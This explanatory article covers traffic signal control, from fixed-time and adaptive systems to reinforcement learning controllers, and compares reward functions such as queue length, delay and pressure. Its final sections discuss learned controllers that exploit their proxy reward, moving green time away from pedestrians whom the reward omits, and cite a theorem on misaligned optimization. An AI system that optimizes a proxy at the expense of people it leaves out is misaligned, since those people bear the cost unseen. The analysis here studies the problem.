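# Reinforcement learning for traffic signals and what its rewards leave out

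## How traffic signals are controlled, from fixed timings to learned ones

For most of the history of traffic signals, engineers have either set the timings in advance or written rules that adjust them as vehicles arrive. Since about 2000, researchers have also trained controllers by reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which software tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually comes to favor the actions that score well. For traffic signals, a higher score usually means that vehicles wait less. A controller can score well and still serve a city badly, because pedestrians also need to cross and ambulances need to get through.

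### One junction

Where a north–south street crosses an east–west street in a country that drives on the right, vehicles from each of the four approaches can turn left, go straight or turn right. Engineers call each of these a movement. If right turns may go at any time, eight movements need a signal. Some of these conflict, so while northbound and southbound traffic can go straight at the same time, neither can go while eastbound traffic is crossing. A phase (British engineers call it a stage) is a set of non-conflicting movements that get green together. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) counts eight non-conflicting pairs among the eight movements, so this crossroads has eight possible two-movement phases.

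The intergreen is the yellow and all-red time between two phases, when no new traffic may enter and vehicles already in the junction can clear it. It typically lasts three to six seconds. Hardly any traffic crosses during it, so every phase change uses up some of the junction's capacity.

A cycle is one full run through the phases, and a phase's split is its share of the cycle. In an 80-second cycle, a phase with 32 seconds of green has a split of 40%. The offset is the time between the start of green at one junction and the start of green at a second junction nearby. The simplest way to set it is to divide the distance between them by the expected speed. If the junctions are 400 meters apart and traffic runs at 50 km/h, an offset of about 29 seconds lets a driver who leaves the first on green reach the second on green. This is called a green wave, and one timed for northbound traffic will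 often stop southbound traffic.

### Fixed-time and actuated control

Fixed-time control repeats a preset plan whatever the traffic. To write the plan an engineer needs a cycle length and a set of splits, and a standard method named after the British researcher F. V. Webster supplies both from vehicle counts. In the form that Wei and colleagues give, the cycle length is

$$C = \frac{N \, t_L}{1 - \dfrac{V_c}{(3600/h) \times PHF \times (v/c)}}$$

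Here $N$ is the number of phases, $t_L$ is the number of seconds lost in each phase as traffic starts up and clears, and $h$ is the number of seconds between successive vehicles in a moving queue. $V_c$ is the sum of the hourly traffic in the busiest lane of each phase. $PHF$ corrects for uneven traffic within the peak hour, and $v/c$ is the fraction of the junction's capacity that the engineer is willing to use.

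Suppose four phases lose 4 seconds each, vehicles follow 2 seconds apart, the peak needs no correction and the engineer aims to use 90% of the intersection's capacity. The formula gives a cycle of about 62 seconds for 1,200 vehicles an hour in the critical lanes, and about 118 seconds for 1,400. Heavier traffic needs a longer cycle because every cycle loses the same 16 seconds, so longer cycles waste a smaller share of the hour. But longer cycles also mean longer reds, and once the cycle is longer than the traffic needs, average delay (travel time beyond what the trip would take with no stopping or slowing) rises with cycle length. Green time is divided in proportion to the traffic in each phase's busiest lane, so a phase with twice the traffic gets twice the green.

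Fixed-time control needs no detectors, and the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* recommends it for closely spaced downtown junctions where traffic is much the same from day to day. A town usually has separate plans for the morning peak, the evening peak and the hours between. The main weakness of these plans is the traffic data they are based on. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981), in *SCOOT*, reported that in many British towns the counts were sparse and frequently months or years old. The Department for Transport, in *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), estimated that plans go out of date by about 3% a year as traffic patterns change. Fixed-time plans also do not adjust when a crash or a burst water main disrupts traffic.

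Actuated control adds detectors, usually loops of wire under the road surface, and a few simple rules. When a phase turns green, it stays green for a set minimum time. After that, each vehicle that crosses the detector restarts a short timer, which American engineers call the passage time. If the timer runs out while someone is waiting elsewhere, the phase ends, or "gaps out". If vehicles keep coming, the phase stays green until it reaches a set maximum and "maxes out". The controller skips any phase that nobody is waiting for. In the semi-actuated version, only the side road has detectors, and the main road stays green until they detect a vehicle.

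These rules respond within seconds, but they don't compare traffic on the different approaches. A few cars can keep their light green until it reaches its maximum time while a long queue waits at the red, because the timer responds only to whether another car arrives in time.

### SCOOT, SCATS and MOVA

Adaptive control continuously recalculates the timings from measured traffic, and it can do this with or without learning. The three classic adaptive systems don't use learning. Engineers wrote the traffic models and decision rules for these systems by hand, and the computer applies them to new data.

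Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory began work on SCOOT, the Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique, in 1973. Its detectors lie as far upstream of the stop line as possible on each street, so that they register a vehicle well before it reaches the signal. The computer uses the usual driving time to predict when the vehicle will arrive and, if the light will be red, adds it to a running estimate of the queue. The estimate is rough because some cars park or turn into a side street on the way, so Hunt and colleagues built in checks to correct it. The software sums the queues into a "Performance Index", which would be zero if every vehicle met only green lights.

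Three optimisers use these estimates. A few seconds before every phase change, the split optimiser moves the change 1 to 4 seconds earlier or later, or leaves it on schedule, depending on which option keeps the fullest approach as far below capacity as possible. Once per cycle, the offset optimiser tests whether shifting all of the junction's signal timings by 4 seconds would shorten the queues on the adjoining streets. Every five minutes, or every two and a half when traffic is building fast, a third optimiser can lengthen or shorten the cycle for a whole group of junctions by 4, 8 or 16 seconds. The target is to keep the busiest junction about 90% full.

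In a network of 50 junctions, this means about 6,000 split decisions an hour, and in the early installations about two-thirds of them left the timing unchanged. The plan therefore changes gradually with the traffic. In street surveys in Glasgow and Coventry, Hunt and colleagues found about 12% less delay on average than under up-to-date fixed-time plans.

SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, dates from the mid-1970s and puts its detectors at the stop line. There they can measure how well traffic uses each green, though they can't detect a queue building far back. The key measure is the degree of saturation, which is 67% if vehicles stream across for 20 seconds of a 30-second green and the other 10 seconds pass in empty gaps. According to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*, the detectors report at the end of every green, and the system then adjusts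 splits, cycle and offsets. Wei and colleagues write that the computer chooses the splits from a stored set of plans, using the saturation it has just measured to calculate what each of the other plans would have produced. The aim is to equalise saturation on conflicting approaches, according to *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills*, from the Australian traffic-planning institute AITPM.

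MOVA (Microprocessor Optimised Vehicle Actuation) is a British system from the 1980s for single junctions. The Department for Transport suggests this kind of isolated control where signals are more than about a kilometer apart and coordinating them is no longer worthwhile. MOVA builds on actuated control but replaces the gap timer with a calculation. During each green, a microprocessor uses detector data to estimate whether extending the green slightly would save approaching vehicles more delay than it would add for those waiting at red. According to the Department, MOVA's two objectives are to minimize delay and maximize capacity.

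### Reinforcement learning at the same junction

In all of these systems, a person wrote the rule for setting green lights from detector readings. With RL, the engineer defines only what counts as a good result, and training produces the rule.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning controller for a crossroads much like the one above. At each decision, the controller receives an observation, which consists of the number of vehicles in every approach lane and how long the current greens have lasted. It then takes an action, in this case by choosing one of the eight phases. Traffic moves, and the controller receives a reward, the number that training pushes it to maximize. The reward here is the total delay of all vehicles on the approaches, with a minus sign in front,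 so that less delay means a higher reward. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, in this case a neural network. Before the policy chooses, the software excludes any phase that would end a green before its minimum time or cut short an intergreen.

The best action for the next few seconds may be a poor one over the next few minutes. Ending a green always costs an intergreen straight away, and the benefit to the waiting queue comes later. RL therefore maximizes a sum of rewards over time,

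$$G^t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, r^{t+i}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each decision and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Kwesiga and colleagues set it at 0.99, which gives a reward 100 decisions ahead about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. At 0.9 that weight would be practically nil, and the controller would learn to care only about the next few changes of the lights.

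Such controllers commonly use a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each phase. In an invented example of one training step, the signal has two phases, with eight cars waiting on the north–south street and three on the east–west street. The reward is minus the number of cars still waiting ten seconds later, and the discount factor is 0.9.

1. The network takes in the two queue lengths and puts out one estimate per phase of the total discounted reward to come: say −60 for north–south green and −75 for east–west green.
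2. The software usually picks the phase with the higher estimate, here north–south. In a small share of steps it picks at random, because otherwise it would never find out whether its low estimates were wrong.
3. Ten seconds pass. Five north–south cars leave and nobody new arrives, so six cars are still waiting and the reward is −6.
4. The network takes in the new queues, and its best estimate for them is −50. Putting the two together gives a revised figure for the original choice: −6 + 0.9 × (−50) = −51.
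5. The original estimate was −60, which now looks 9 too low. The software nudges the network's weights so that next time its estimate for north–south green in this situation comes out a little nearer to −51.

The revised figure is partly a guess, since the −50 came from the same network. The measured −6 anchors the process. Over many steps, the measured rewards spread back through the estimates until the estimates roughly agree with one another, a condition known as the Bellman equation. To keep the process stable, programmers usually store past steps, retrain the network on random batches of them, and compute the revised figures with an older copy of the network.

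Early studies kept the estimates in a table, with one row for each traffic situation. With eight lanes holding anywhere from 0 to 20 cars each, that table would need about 38 billion rows, and the controller would learn nothing about eight waiting cars from its experience with seven. A neural network gives similar estimates for similar queues. Policy-gradient methods, which Kwesiga and colleagues' controller uses, directly adjust the probability of choosing each phase, raising it for phases that turned out better than expected.

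Controlling a network of junctions is harder, since one controller for ten junctions with eight phases each would have to choose among more than a billion combinations at every decision. Many researchers therefore give each junction its own controller, but each controller then learns from traffic that its neighbors keep changing as they learn. Wei and colleagues warn that in complicated networks such training often fails to converge unless the controllers share information.

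### Why training happens in simulators

Records from existing signals are little help for learning, because those signals follow set plans and the records hardly show what a different plan would have done. A learning system has to try the alternatives itself, which commonly takes thousands of simulated runs. Most of the alternatives it tries early in training are bad, and Wei and colleagues point out that on a real street they would cause traffic jams.

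Researchers use software that simulates each vehicle separately, second by second. SUMO, an open-source simulator developed mainly by the German Aerospace Center, lets an outside program read the state of the roads and set the lights while the simulation runs. CityFlow is similar and can split the work across many processor threads, which makes it suitable for experiments on a whole city.

These simulators assume that drivers follow one another and change lanes according to formulas. More importantly, the researcher usually fixes the list of vehicles beforehand, with an origin, destination and departure time for each, so the same trips take place however fast or slow the signals make them. The simulation therefore leaves out people who would take the bus if driving were too slow. It also leaves out induced demand, where people start driving because the road has become quicker.

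Kwesiga and colleagues trained and tested a learned controller in the SUMO traffic simulator. It reduced delay across the junction's movements by 11 to 32% compared with well-tuned actuated control, which is harder to beat than the fixed-time plans many reinforcement learning studies use for comparison. A version trained on a single pattern of trips performed well on similar patterns but worse on very different ones, while a version trained on varied patterns beat actuated control even on trips unlike those in its training. These results are encouraging, but they come from one invented junction with no right turns and with SUMO's default driver settings. Hunt and colleagues also tested SCOOT in simulation, but they still sent instrumented cars around Glasgow because they did not think simulation would reliably predict its performance on the street.

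### From lookup tables to language models

Computers first controlled city traffic signals in the early 1960s, and about 250 such systems were operating worldwide by the start of the 1980s. The earliest study of reinforcement learning for signals that Wei and colleagues list is Marco Wiering's, from 2000. For the next decade or so, most researchers used lookup tables and coarse descriptions of traffic, usually at a handful of simulated junctions, although one group had modeled 59 real junctions by 2013. Researchers began using deep neural networks around 2016, some of which took an image of vehicle positions as input. By 2020 a simulated network could include more than 2,000 junctions, though most experiments used fewer than twenty.

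In 2025 and 2026 some groups began using RL to train language models to control signals, so that the controller works from a written description of the queues and can give an explanation with its choice of phase. *Intelligent traffic signal control based on reinforcement learning* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists the older difficulties of computing demands, the need for data and poor transfer to new traffic conditions.

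### Why every controller needs a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of the goal people care about. SCOOT's sum of queues and SCATS's degree of saturation are both proxies. Even the gap timer in an actuated signal substitutes for a judgment about whether the green is still useful.

Any automatic controller has to choose between phases every few seconds, and it can compare them only by a figure it can compute from its detectors in that time. No detector measures whether a street works well for the people who use it. Even average travel time, a far narrower goal and the one RL studies most often state, can't be measured when the controller has to choose. Wei and colleagues note that the controller generally has no data on where a car is going. The car's travel time is also complete only at the end of the trip, after several junctions have affected it. Researchers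 therefore reward something the controller can measure immediately, such as a shorter queue.

Something else has to protect whatever the performance measure omits. Wei and colleagues describe the purpose of signal control as the safe and efficient movement of vehicles, but they measure only efficiency, because keeping conflicting movements apart takes care of safety. They mention pedestrians mainly as a reason for a minimum green time.

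Older systems have the same weakness, but their design limits its effects. SCOOT shifts each phase change by only a few seconds at a time and keeps the phases in an order set by an engineer, and anyone can read the rules of an actuated signal. An RL controller that can pick any phase at each decision has many more ways to increase its reward, including some that make things worse for people the reward leaves out.

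## What delay, queue, throughput and pressure rewards measure

Researchers train RL controllers using several proxies for average travel time, such as queue length, total delay and average speed. These measures are usually correlated, but they rank some situations differently. At one simulated junction with light traffic, the average wait was 6 seconds with one reward and 28 seconds with another.

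### The common rewards

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formulas. In slightly simplified notation, $q_i$ is the number of cars queuing in lane $i$, $w_v$ is the waiting time of car $v$, $s_v$ is its speed, $s_{\max}$ is the speed limit and $n$ is the number of cars on the approaches. Each simulator step lasts $\delta$ seconds, and the inner sum for delay runs over the steps since the last decision.

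| Reward | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | $-\sum_i q_i$ | Minus the number of cars queuing |
| Waiting time | $-\sum_v w_v$ | Minus the seconds that cars have stood still |
| Delay | $-D_t$, where $D_t = \sum_v \sum \delta\,(1 - s_v/s_{\max})$ | Minus the time lost to driving below the limit |
| Change in delay | $D_{t-1} - D_t$ | Delay in the previous interval minus delay in this one |
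| Average speed | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_v s_v/s_{\max}$ | Mean speed as a share of the limit |
| Throughput | $N_t$ | Cars that have cleared the junction since the last decision |

A car moving at half the speed limit accumulates half a second of delay every second. Queue length and waiting time leave this delay out because the car is still moving. Average speed, as a fraction of the limit, equals one minus the delay per second per car, so it doesn't reflect how many cars there are. One stationary car out of two gives the same average as ten out of twenty, although the second case has ten times as much delay. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues also tried multiplying average speed by an estimate of demand, so that good speeds in heavy traffic earn a larger reward.

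Two studies can use the same name for different quantities. A survey by Wei and colleagues found that some researchers count a car's waiting time from when it enters the road network, while others reset it to zero whenever the car moves. Under the second definition, a car that stops for 15 seconds, drives for 15 and stops for another 30 has a waiting time of 30 seconds, not 45. If a car creeps forward in a long queue, its recorded wait keeps returning to zero.

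### Twelve cars against one

Suppose twelve cars have waited 10 seconds each on a main road, and one car has waited 100 seconds on a side street. The next green can clear either street but not both, and the reward is the negative of some measure of the cars still waiting afterward. If we ignore the few seconds that pass in the meantime, the controller earns the most reward by clearing the street where that measure is larger.

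| Figure | Main road | Side street | Street to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 12 | 1 | Main road |
| Summed waiting time | 120 | 100 | Main road |
| Summed squared waiting time | 1,200 | 10,000 | Side street |
| Longest wait | 10 | 100 | Side street |

A reward based on queue length gives a lone car the same weight whether it has waited 10 seconds or 100. Squaring each car's waiting time makes long waits count for much more, and a reward based on the longest wait counts only the worst-off driver. Choosing among these rewards means choosing how to share waiting among drivers, even when a designer picks one for convenience.

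The two roads score almost the same on summed waiting time here only because it includes all the waiting so far. If the reward counts just the waiting since the last decision, another ten seconds at red adds 120 car-seconds on the main road and 10 on the side street, the same ratio as for queue length. The choice also changes the total that the controller minimizes over a whole run. Counting each second of waiting once gives total waiting time. Counting a car's whole accumulated wait again every second gives $1 + 2 + \dots + w = w(w+1)/2$ for a wait of $w$ seconds, which is roughly half its square. One 100-second wait then counts as much as about 92 ten-second waits, rather than ten.

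### When shorter queues mean less delay

According to Little's law, the average number of people or cars in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time each spends there. If 600 cars an hour reach a junction, one every six seconds, and each waits 30 seconds on average, the average queue is five cars.

Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, derive what amounts to the same law for a fixed group of cars. Count the queue once every second until the last of $N$ cars has left, after $\tau$ seconds. A car that waits 20 seconds appears in 20 of the counts, so adding up all the counts gives the total waiting time. If $\bar q$ is the average queue, that total is $\tau \bar q$, and the average travel time is

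$$\bar T = \frac{\tau \bar q}{N} + \frac{l}{\mu}$$

where $l$ is the length of the road and $\mu$ is the speed of an unobstructed car. The signal has no effect on $l/\mu$. A controller that minimizes the summed queue therefore also minimizes average travel time, even though it never measures a single trip.

Zheng and colleagues trained their controller, LIT, with a reward based only on queue length. In a simulation of one junction with steady traffic, it almost matched the timing formula that is optimal for such traffic, with an average travel time of 31.7 seconds. A reward based on the number of cars on the approaches, moving or not, gave 33.2 seconds, and one based on delay gave 105.6 seconds.

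The equivalence holds only if delay means time spent stopped, because a slow-moving car loses time without being counted in the queue. The detectors must also cover the whole queue, since cars beyond their range don't reduce the controller's reward, and policies must be compared on the same arriving cars. In a network, a junction can shorten its own queue by sending cars into a longer one at a neighboring junction, so the equivalence holds for the whole network only if the queues at all junctions are added together.

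Zheng and colleagues' proof also assumes no discounting. At a discount factor of 0.8, which several of these studies use, a car that waits forever adds at most $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ units to the discounted queue total. If stopping the main road to release that car would add more than 5 units, the best policy under this reward is never to release it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 100 units.

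Even when all the conditions hold, Little's law applies only to the average. Twelve waits of 10 seconds and one wait of 120 seconds add the same amount to the summed queue.

### IntelliLight and weighted sums

Before this argument for using queue length alone, many researchers combined several measures, hoping that each would make up for what the others missed. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *IntelliLight*, used six:

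$$r = -0.25\sum L - 0.25\sum D - 0.25\sum W - 5C + N + T$$

$L$ is the queue in each lane, $D$ is one minus the ratio of the lane's average speed to the speed limit, and $W$ is waiting time, which resets for each car when it moves. $C$ is 1 if the controller has just changed phase and 0 otherwise. $N$ is the number of cars that got through, and $T$ is the total minutes those cars spent on the approach.

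A phase change subtracts 5 points from the reward, as much as 20 queuing cars do at one decision. $D$ can't exceed 1 per lane, so a completely blocked lane subtracts only a quarter of a point through that term, whether it holds one car or thirty. The weight on $T$, as printed, is positive, so a released car adds more to the reward the longer it has been there. This encourages the controller to release long-delayed cars but also rewards it for the delay.

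The controller still performed well in simulations fed with traffic counts from 24 junctions in Jinan, China. Cars spent an average of 50 seconds on the approaches, compared with 65 under a rule based on the number of waiting cars and 85 under fixed-time control. But Zheng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later found that different mixes of waiting time and queue length in the reward produced very different travel times. When they simulated four Los Angeles junctions together, average travel time was 127 seconds with their system, LIT, and 375 with IntelliLight. The two systems also received different inputs, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reward.

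In their steady-traffic test, adding queue length to the delay reward cut travel time from 105.6 seconds to 40.0, still worse than using queue length alone. If they defined delay by lane, as IntelliLight does, that would help explain the poor result, because a lane with one stopped car would count as much as a lane with twenty. Choosing weights for the combined reward is a separate problem, for which the survey by Wei and colleagues found no principled method.

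### Max-pressure control

A queue reward measures only the queue before the junction. If the road after the junction is full, a green light moves cars from one queue to the next or moves none. Pressure accounts for both roads by subtracting the queue after the junction from the queue before it.

The idea comes from radio networks, where Tassiulas and Ephremides used it in 1992 to decide which links should transmit. Pravin Varaiya adapted it to traffic signals in 2013, as did another group independently at about the same time. Varaiya's max-pressure rule is adaptive control without learning. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, set out the steps. For each movement from road $l$ to road $m$, the controller computes

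$$w(l,m) = x(l,m) - \sum_p r(m,p)\, x(m,p)$$

where $x(l,m)$ is the number of cars waiting to make the movement, and $r(m,p)$ is the share of cars on road $m$ that will go on to road $p$. It multiplies each result by the rate at which the movement discharges cars on green, adds up the movements in each phase, and gives green to the phase with the highest total.

Suppose ten northbound cars are waiting. On the road ahead, eight cars are queuing to go straight and four to turn left. Three-quarters of drivers there go straight, so the northbound figure is $10 - (0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 4) = 3$. Five eastbound cars are waiting to enter an empty road, so the eastbound figure is 5. If both movements discharge one car every two seconds, the pressures are 1.5 and 2.5, and the eastbound cars get the green although their queue is half as long.

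Varaiya proved that max-pressure control keeps a network stable if some way of dividing green time could serve the average demand on every movement with a little to spare. Stable here means that the average total queue stays below some finite limit however long the system runs. Max-pressure control needs no forecast or central computer to do this. No controller can stabilize a network if demand exceeds what any division of green time could serve.

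The proof tracks the sum of the squared queues, $|X|^2$. Under max-pressure control, its expected change in one step is at most $k - \varepsilon|X|$, where $k$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive constants. When the queues are long enough, this bound is negative, so the queues shrink on average. Over a long period, the average queue can't exceed $k/\varepsilon$. That limit may be very large, particularly when demand is close to capacity, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any individual driver a short wait.

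It also assumes an idealized street network. Queues take up no space, so a full road never blocks the junction behind it, and cars leaving one junction join the next queue immediately. Each turning movement has its own queue, and the share of drivers making each turn is known and doesn't change with the signals. Al Asif and colleagues add that radio links can switch with almost no loss, while traffic signals lose time in every intergreen, and that data networks have no equivalent of pedestrians.

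Some later versions try to account for limited road space, but they have to choose how. *CityLight* (2024) points out that a long road holds more cars, so a signal using plain counts can keep giving it green while cars on shorter roads are stuck. It counts cars per unit of road length instead. According to work that Al Asif and colleagues review, dividing by a road's capacity has the opposite weakness, because each car on a small road then counts for more, and in light traffic small roads can get needlessly long greens. Another version uses the time since the first car in line entered the network, so in the example of the twelve cars and the one, it would probably give the side street green.

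### PressLight

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *PressLight*, turned pressure into a reward for RL:

$$r = -\sum_{(l,m)} \left| \frac{x(l)}{x_{\max}(l)} - \frac{x(m)}{x_{\max}(m)} \right|$$

Each fraction is the number of cars in a lane divided by the number it can hold. Because of the absolute value, this reward measures imbalance, not congestion. If every lane before and after the junction is 80% full, the reward is zero, which is the best possible score and the same as for empty streets. If the road ahead then clears to 20%, the reward for that movement falls to −0.6, although traffic has improved.

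The PressLight paper argues that a controller with this reward will keep traffic stable and minimize travel time on a main road where demand is within capacity, side streets have unlimited room and nobody makes a U-turn. The paper adapts Varaiya's proof by replacing car counts with densities. But Varaiya's rule gives green to the phase with the most pressure, while the RL controller minimizes the imbalance that remains over time, and the paper doesn't show that the two lead to the same choices.

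The case for the reward is therefore mostly experimental. On a simulated main road with six junctions and steady heavy traffic, average travel time was 160 seconds under PressLight, 233 under IntelliLight and 262 under max-pressure control. PressLight observes more than IntelliLight, including cars on the roads leaving the junction. With those extra observations and IntelliLight's reward, travel time was 200 seconds, so slightly more than half of the improvement over IntelliLight came with the change of reward. When the heavy traffic had a peak, the new reward accounted for only 12 of the 74 seconds saved.

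In the same experiments, trips in simulated traffic from Qingdao Road in Jinan averaged 567 seconds under max-pressure control and 317 under a fixed-time plan. Max-pressure did better than the fixed plan on most of the other roads, but its stability guarantee does not ensure fast trips.

### Twelve rewards at one Manchester junction

Comparing rewards across papers is hard because the junctions, traffic and learning methods all differ. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues held these fixed. They modeled a real four-arm junction in Greater Manchester, using three and a half months of sensor data. Their controllers obeyed realistic minimum greens and intergreens, and chose only between serving the main road and serving the side roads. The model left out pedestrians and the phase that serves them.

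They trained ten controllers on each reward, kept the best one, and tested it in 100 half-hour simulations at each of three traffic levels. The highest level, 2,400 vehicles an hour, was slightly more than the junction can handle. The table below shows the average number of seconds each vehicle stood still. The last two rows are for methods that don't use learning, a common British form of actuated control and a rule that always serves the longest queue.

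| Reward or rule | 1,714 vehicles/hour | 2,117 vehicles/hour | 2,400 vehicles/hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed × demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Queue length, squared | 6.4 | 8.6 | 16.2 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Change in queue length | 6.5 | 9.0 | 18.9 |
| Delay | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Change in delay | 8.3 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Waiting time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
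| Change in waiting time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Actuated control | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |
| Longest queue first | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |

The top few rewards are too close to rank with confidence. Keeping only the best of ten training runs hides how often each reward produced a bad controller, and a different ten runs might have changed the order. The published figures for queue length are identical to those for delay divided by demand, a variant not shown here, which may be a copying error. The large differences are more informative. The throughput reward did far worse than everything else, including actuated control. Controllers trained to reduce waiting time produced much longer waits in heavy traffic than those trained on speed, although the researchers judged them all on waiting time.

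### Hard to learn or wrong?

A reward can fail because it is wrong, meaning that even the best policy for it serves the goal badly, or because it is hard to learn from, meaning that its best policy is fine but training doesn't find it. More training or a better algorithm can help when a reward is hard to learn from, but when the reward is wrong, they only make the controller better at pursuing it.

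Scoring a controller on both its own reward and the goal can help show whether the training or the reward is at fault. If a second controller, trained on something else, scores higher on the first one's reward, training failed to find the best policy. If the first controller has the best score on its own reward and traffic is still bad, the reward is wrong.

For changes in delay, algebra is enough. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the total reward is

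$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}(D_{t-1} - D_t) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

$D_0$ is fixed before the controller makes its first choice. The remaining term is the ordinary delay reward multiplied by a constant, so the two rewards have the same best policy, apart from small differences in which cars each term counts. Yet at the highest traffic level, the Manchester controllers averaged 15.8 seconds of waiting with one reward and 22.5 seconds with the other, a gap that must come from training. The same algebra applies to rewards based on queue length and on its change, which performed almost identically until traffic became very heavy.

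Waiting time also seems hard to learn from, since the controllers trained on speed achieved less waiting than those trained on waiting time itself. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that this is because waiting time depends on earlier moments that the controller may not observe, while speeds and queue lengths describe a single moment, which suits the learning method. They also note that rewards based on waiting time or queue length don't penalize the controller when cars move slowly through congestion.

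The timing of decisions may have added a bias that the paper doesn't discuss. The next decision comes 0.6 seconds after extending a green, but only after an intergreen and a minimum green when the phase changes. The discount factor of 0.8 applies per decision, however long it lasts, so many seconds of waiting during a phase change count as a single penalty. This could make controllers too reluctant to change phase. If so, the reward used the right quantity but was implemented slightly wrong.

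Throughput has the opposite bias. A phase change is credited with all the cars that clear during a much longer interval, so it can look better than several short extensions. Throughput is also a poor proxy for waiting in light traffic, however well the controller learns. As long as a junction keeps up with demand, every car that arrives eventually leaves, so a good controller and a mediocre one have nearly the same throughput over an hour. The Manchester results don't include each controller's throughput, so they don't show how much of the failure came from the reward and how much from training.

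### Rewards that make signals flicker

Some trained controllers change phase far more often than the traffic justifies, a fault researchers call flicker. With a five-second intergreen, 10-second greens waste a third of the time, compared with a seventh for 30-second greens.

In heavy traffic, a queue or delay reward already penalizes flicker, because the lost green time makes queues grow. Flicker there suggests that the controller has learned badly or discounts future rewards too steeply. The longest-queue rule at Manchester flickered because it changed phase as soon as the moving traffic was slightly less dense than the stationary queue, and it lost too much time between phases. The best learned controller, by contrast, seemed to balance the waiting queue against the time lost in changing phase.

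A reward based on waiting may not distinguish between signal policies that differ only when the street is empty. The IntelliLight paper gives an example in which traffic arrives only from the north and south, for the first 80 seconds of every two minutes. One policy gives this traffic 80 seconds of green and then 40 seconds of red. Another also gives it 80 seconds of green, but then changes the lights every 10 seconds for the remaining 40. Nobody waits under either policy, so both earn the same reward, and more training would not steer the controller away from the unnecessary changes.

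The usual remedies for frequent phase changes are a minimum green or a penalty for each change, such as IntelliLight's 5 points. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues used no penalty because the signal equipment already limits how quickly phases can change. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Noise Injection* (Velasquez Ortiz, Lárraga Ramírez and colleagues, 2026) combined a flicker penalty with queue length, because small random variations in traffic can trigger premature changes. In simulations based on traffic in a Mexican city, its controller changed phases more steadily and cut queues by up to 40% in heavy traffic. The controller also used a different network design and was trained with random noise, so the 40% doesn't measure the penalty's effect alone.

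*Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) replaces the delay penalty with a reward for keeping the current phase, in proportion to how well cars are flowing through it. This discourages needless changes without a fixed rule, and the researchers hope that smoother traffic will also reduce emissions. But the controller can keep earning this reward by holding the green on a busy main road for as long as cars keep coming. A lone car waiting on the side street doesn't reduce the reward, so it could wait that whole time unless another reward term or a maximum green time prevents it.

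## What happens when a reward leaves something out

Most rewards count the lone car on the side street, even if traffic on a busy main road outweighs it, but most leave out people waiting to cross on foot. The argument that these people will lose out has four steps.

1. Green time is scarce. While one phase is green, everyone whose movement conflicts with it has to wait.
2. The reward measures only some of the people using the junction, such as those in vehicles.
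3. Training moves green time to wherever it raises the reward most.
4. People whom the reward doesn't measure lose green time until they reach some limit that comes from outside the reward.

Suppose a junction repeats a 90-second cycle and loses 10 seconds to intergreens, which leaves 80 seconds of green. Vehicles get 50 seconds, and pedestrians get the other 30 in a separate phase when all traffic stops. If the reward measures only vehicle delay, every second moved from pedestrians to vehicles raises the reward slightly, and nothing in the reward limits how many seconds are moved. If the signal equipment enforces a 7-second minimum for pedestrians, they end up with 7 seconds and vehicles with 73.

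Ignoring the time a queue takes to clear, someone who arrives at a random moment waits on average $(C-g)^2/2C$ seconds, where $C$ is the length of the cycle and $g$ is the length of that person's green. The average pedestrian wait therefore rises from 20 seconds to 38, and the average wait in a vehicle falls from 8.9 seconds to 1.6. If equal numbers of people arrive on foot and in vehicles, the average wait over everyone rises from about 14 seconds to 20. But if more than about two and a half people arrive in vehicles for each one on foot, total waiting time falls. We can tell from the argument who loses, but whether the junction as a whole gets worse depends on how many people lose and how much their time should count.

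### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this argument. They describe the state of the world as a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, each measuring something a person cares about. Their assumptions are:

- The person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute.
- A state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also strictly increases with every attribute. Attributes therefore compete for a limited resource.
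- Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$.
- The optimizer pursues a continuous proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and strictly increases with each of those.
- The optimizer keeps going until the proxy approaches the highest value that any possible state allows.

By the theorem, if this process settles at some state $s^*$, then every attribute $k$ that the proxy omits is at its minimum, $s^*_k = b_k$. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it a little and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process couldn't have settled there. In the junction example, the attributes are vehicle green $v$ and pedestrian green $p$, the constraint is $v + p - 80 \le 0$, and the minimum for $p$ is 7.

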